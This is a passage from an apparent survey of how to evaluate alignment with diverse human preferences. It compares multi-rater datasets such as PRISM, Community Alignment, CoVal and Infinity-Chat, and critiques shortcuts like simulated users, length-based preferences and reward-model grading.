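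When several answers tie for best, a test should accept all of them. Suppose readers accept both the medium and the short summary and reject the long one. If a benchmark counts only the medium summary as correct, a policy that writes each acceptable summary half the time scores 50%. Two figures describe a policy better: the share of its responses that readers accept, and the share of acceptable answers that it ever writes. The mixed policy scores 100% on both, while one that always writes the medium summary scores 100% on the first and 50% on the second.

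Such a test needs people to judge each response separately, as participants did in the study by Chua and colleagues. Of their 625 acceptances, only 286 went to the winning response for a prompt. A benchmark that kept one winner per prompt would count the other 339 as errors.

### Data with several judgements

Few datasets have enough votes, or enough information about voters, for these measures. The best-known ones have different gaps.

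In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people talk with 21 language models about topics they chose, including their values and controversial subjects. Participants rated responses on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect" without seeing the underlying score of 1 to 100. The dataset links every rating to a profile of the person, which makes it useful for personalisation. But because people wrote their own prompts, almost no response was rated by more than one person. PRISM therefore can't be used to calculate vote shares, and a difference between two groups' ratings may come from what they asked. The models were also instructed to keep responses under 50 words, which removes much of the disagreement about length.

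Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced Community Alignment, a preference dataset in which many people judge the same responses. They were mainly concerned that the responses in preference datasets are too alike. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, participants differed widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular answers, and in whether they preferred answers that stressed self-expression or security. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers were secular and stressed self-expression. Four ordinary samples included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. Asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

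Similar responses limit what training can achieve. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label PRISM responses by how well they matched a chosen value, then trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. DPO and the other fine-tuning methods did little better than chance at steering the models towards that value when trained on ordinary samples, but win rates rose to around 70–90% with deliberately varied ones. Similar responses also weaken a test set, because two methods can look equally good when none of its pairs would reveal the difference between them.

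CoVal has both varied responses and several votes on each. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt twice, once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world. The two rankings can differ sharply. For a prompt about whether people should stop eating beef, one participant ranked a response about culinary heritage first personally and last for the world. A researcher who builds preference profiles from CoVal, as Holliday and colleagues did, therefore has to choose which ranking to use as well as which voting rule.

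CoVal's prompts are synthetic and deliberately contentious, and a model wrote the responses to represent different viewpoints. In 41% of assessments, participants said they were not at all likely to ask such a question. Disagreement rates in CoVal therefore don't indicate how often ordinary users disagree.

Infinity-Chat offers more votes per item. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgements for each example, on open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time. They found that language models, reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on responses that divided annotators. Any scorer would show some of this drop, because chance accounts for more of the difference between average ratings when responses are close in quality.

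| Dataset | Size | People | People judging the same responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 ratings | 1,500 from 75 countries | One |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons, 66% not in English | 3,603 from five countries | At least ten on 2,582 prompts |
| CoVal | 1,399 profiles of four responses | About 1,000 from 19 countries | About 17 |
| Infinity-Chat | 31,250 judgements | Not listed | 25 |

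None of these datasets represents the world's users. PRISM participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated. CoVal also required English, and more than a third of its participants lived in the United States. Community Alignment covers English and four other languages, but only five countries. Even with ten votes on a pair of responses, the estimated preference split is typically off by about 16 percentage points when people are evenly divided.

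Newer benchmarks add their own selection effects. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) introduces PersonalRewardBench, which contains preferences from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users. The benchmark excludes PRISM pairs with similar ratings and keeps those on which five AI judges disagreed most. These filters make it good at detecting personalisation, but accuracy on it is weak evidence of performance on everyday requests, and it can't test how a method handles ties. *CommunityBench* (2026) tests alignment with communities instead of individuals. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a review which found that 97.1% of 105 cultural benchmarks focused on majorities. The survey recommends checking both which places a benchmark covers and whether it preserves differences within a culture.

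### Common shortcuts

Simulated users cost little and researchers know their true preferences, so they are suitable for checking whether an algorithm recovers the groups or rewards that it should in theory. Results from simulated users are much weaker evidence that people will benefit. The users that Kirk and colleagues simulated in PRISM-X got individual judgements wrong. They also raised different topics from the real users, were far more alike and had a stronger bias towards responses in particular positions.

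An evaluation will understate the benefit of handling disagreement if its simulated users are too alike. Using personas with opposite tastes can overstate the benefit, because real groups overlap and their members are inconsistent. Simulated users may still be adequate for comparing models' average quality, but evaluating methods for richer preferences involves testing claims about individuals and groups.

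Some experiments define preferences by length, as Shirali and colleagues did with their simulated annotators. Length is easy to measure, and real annotators often disagree about it. But a policy can satisfy a preference for length without learning anything about content, and a rule based on length produces perfectly consistent labels unless researchers add noise. Length can also distort the evaluation, as when most of the ranked-choice method's advantage over DPO disappeared under length-controlled scoring. A more convincing experiment would include at least one preference on which annotators disagree about content, tested on responses of similar length.

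If a reward model stands in for people and both supplies the labels and grades the results, a high score shows that training worked, but the policy may have learned the reward model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used one judge for both, because they were testing whether different training responses make a value easier to learn. Their design doesn't show whether people who hold the value would like the result. A single-score reward model is also unsuitable for testing methods that handle cyclic preferences or differences between groups, because its preferences contain neither. Grading with a different reward model catches some overfitting, but two models trained on similar pooled labels may both favour what the majority likes.

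Most experiments on these methods use models with eight billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the strongest current ones. Mathematical results, such as what can be learned from anonymous labels, don't depend on model size. Zhang and colleagues' finding about similar responses held at both eight and 70 billion parameters. Differences of a few points between two losses are less likely to carry over to larger models, which start from a different reference policy and may fit conflicting feedback more easily. For example, MO-ODPO's range of trade-offs nearly vanished when Lee and colleagues tried the method on a smaller model with less training.
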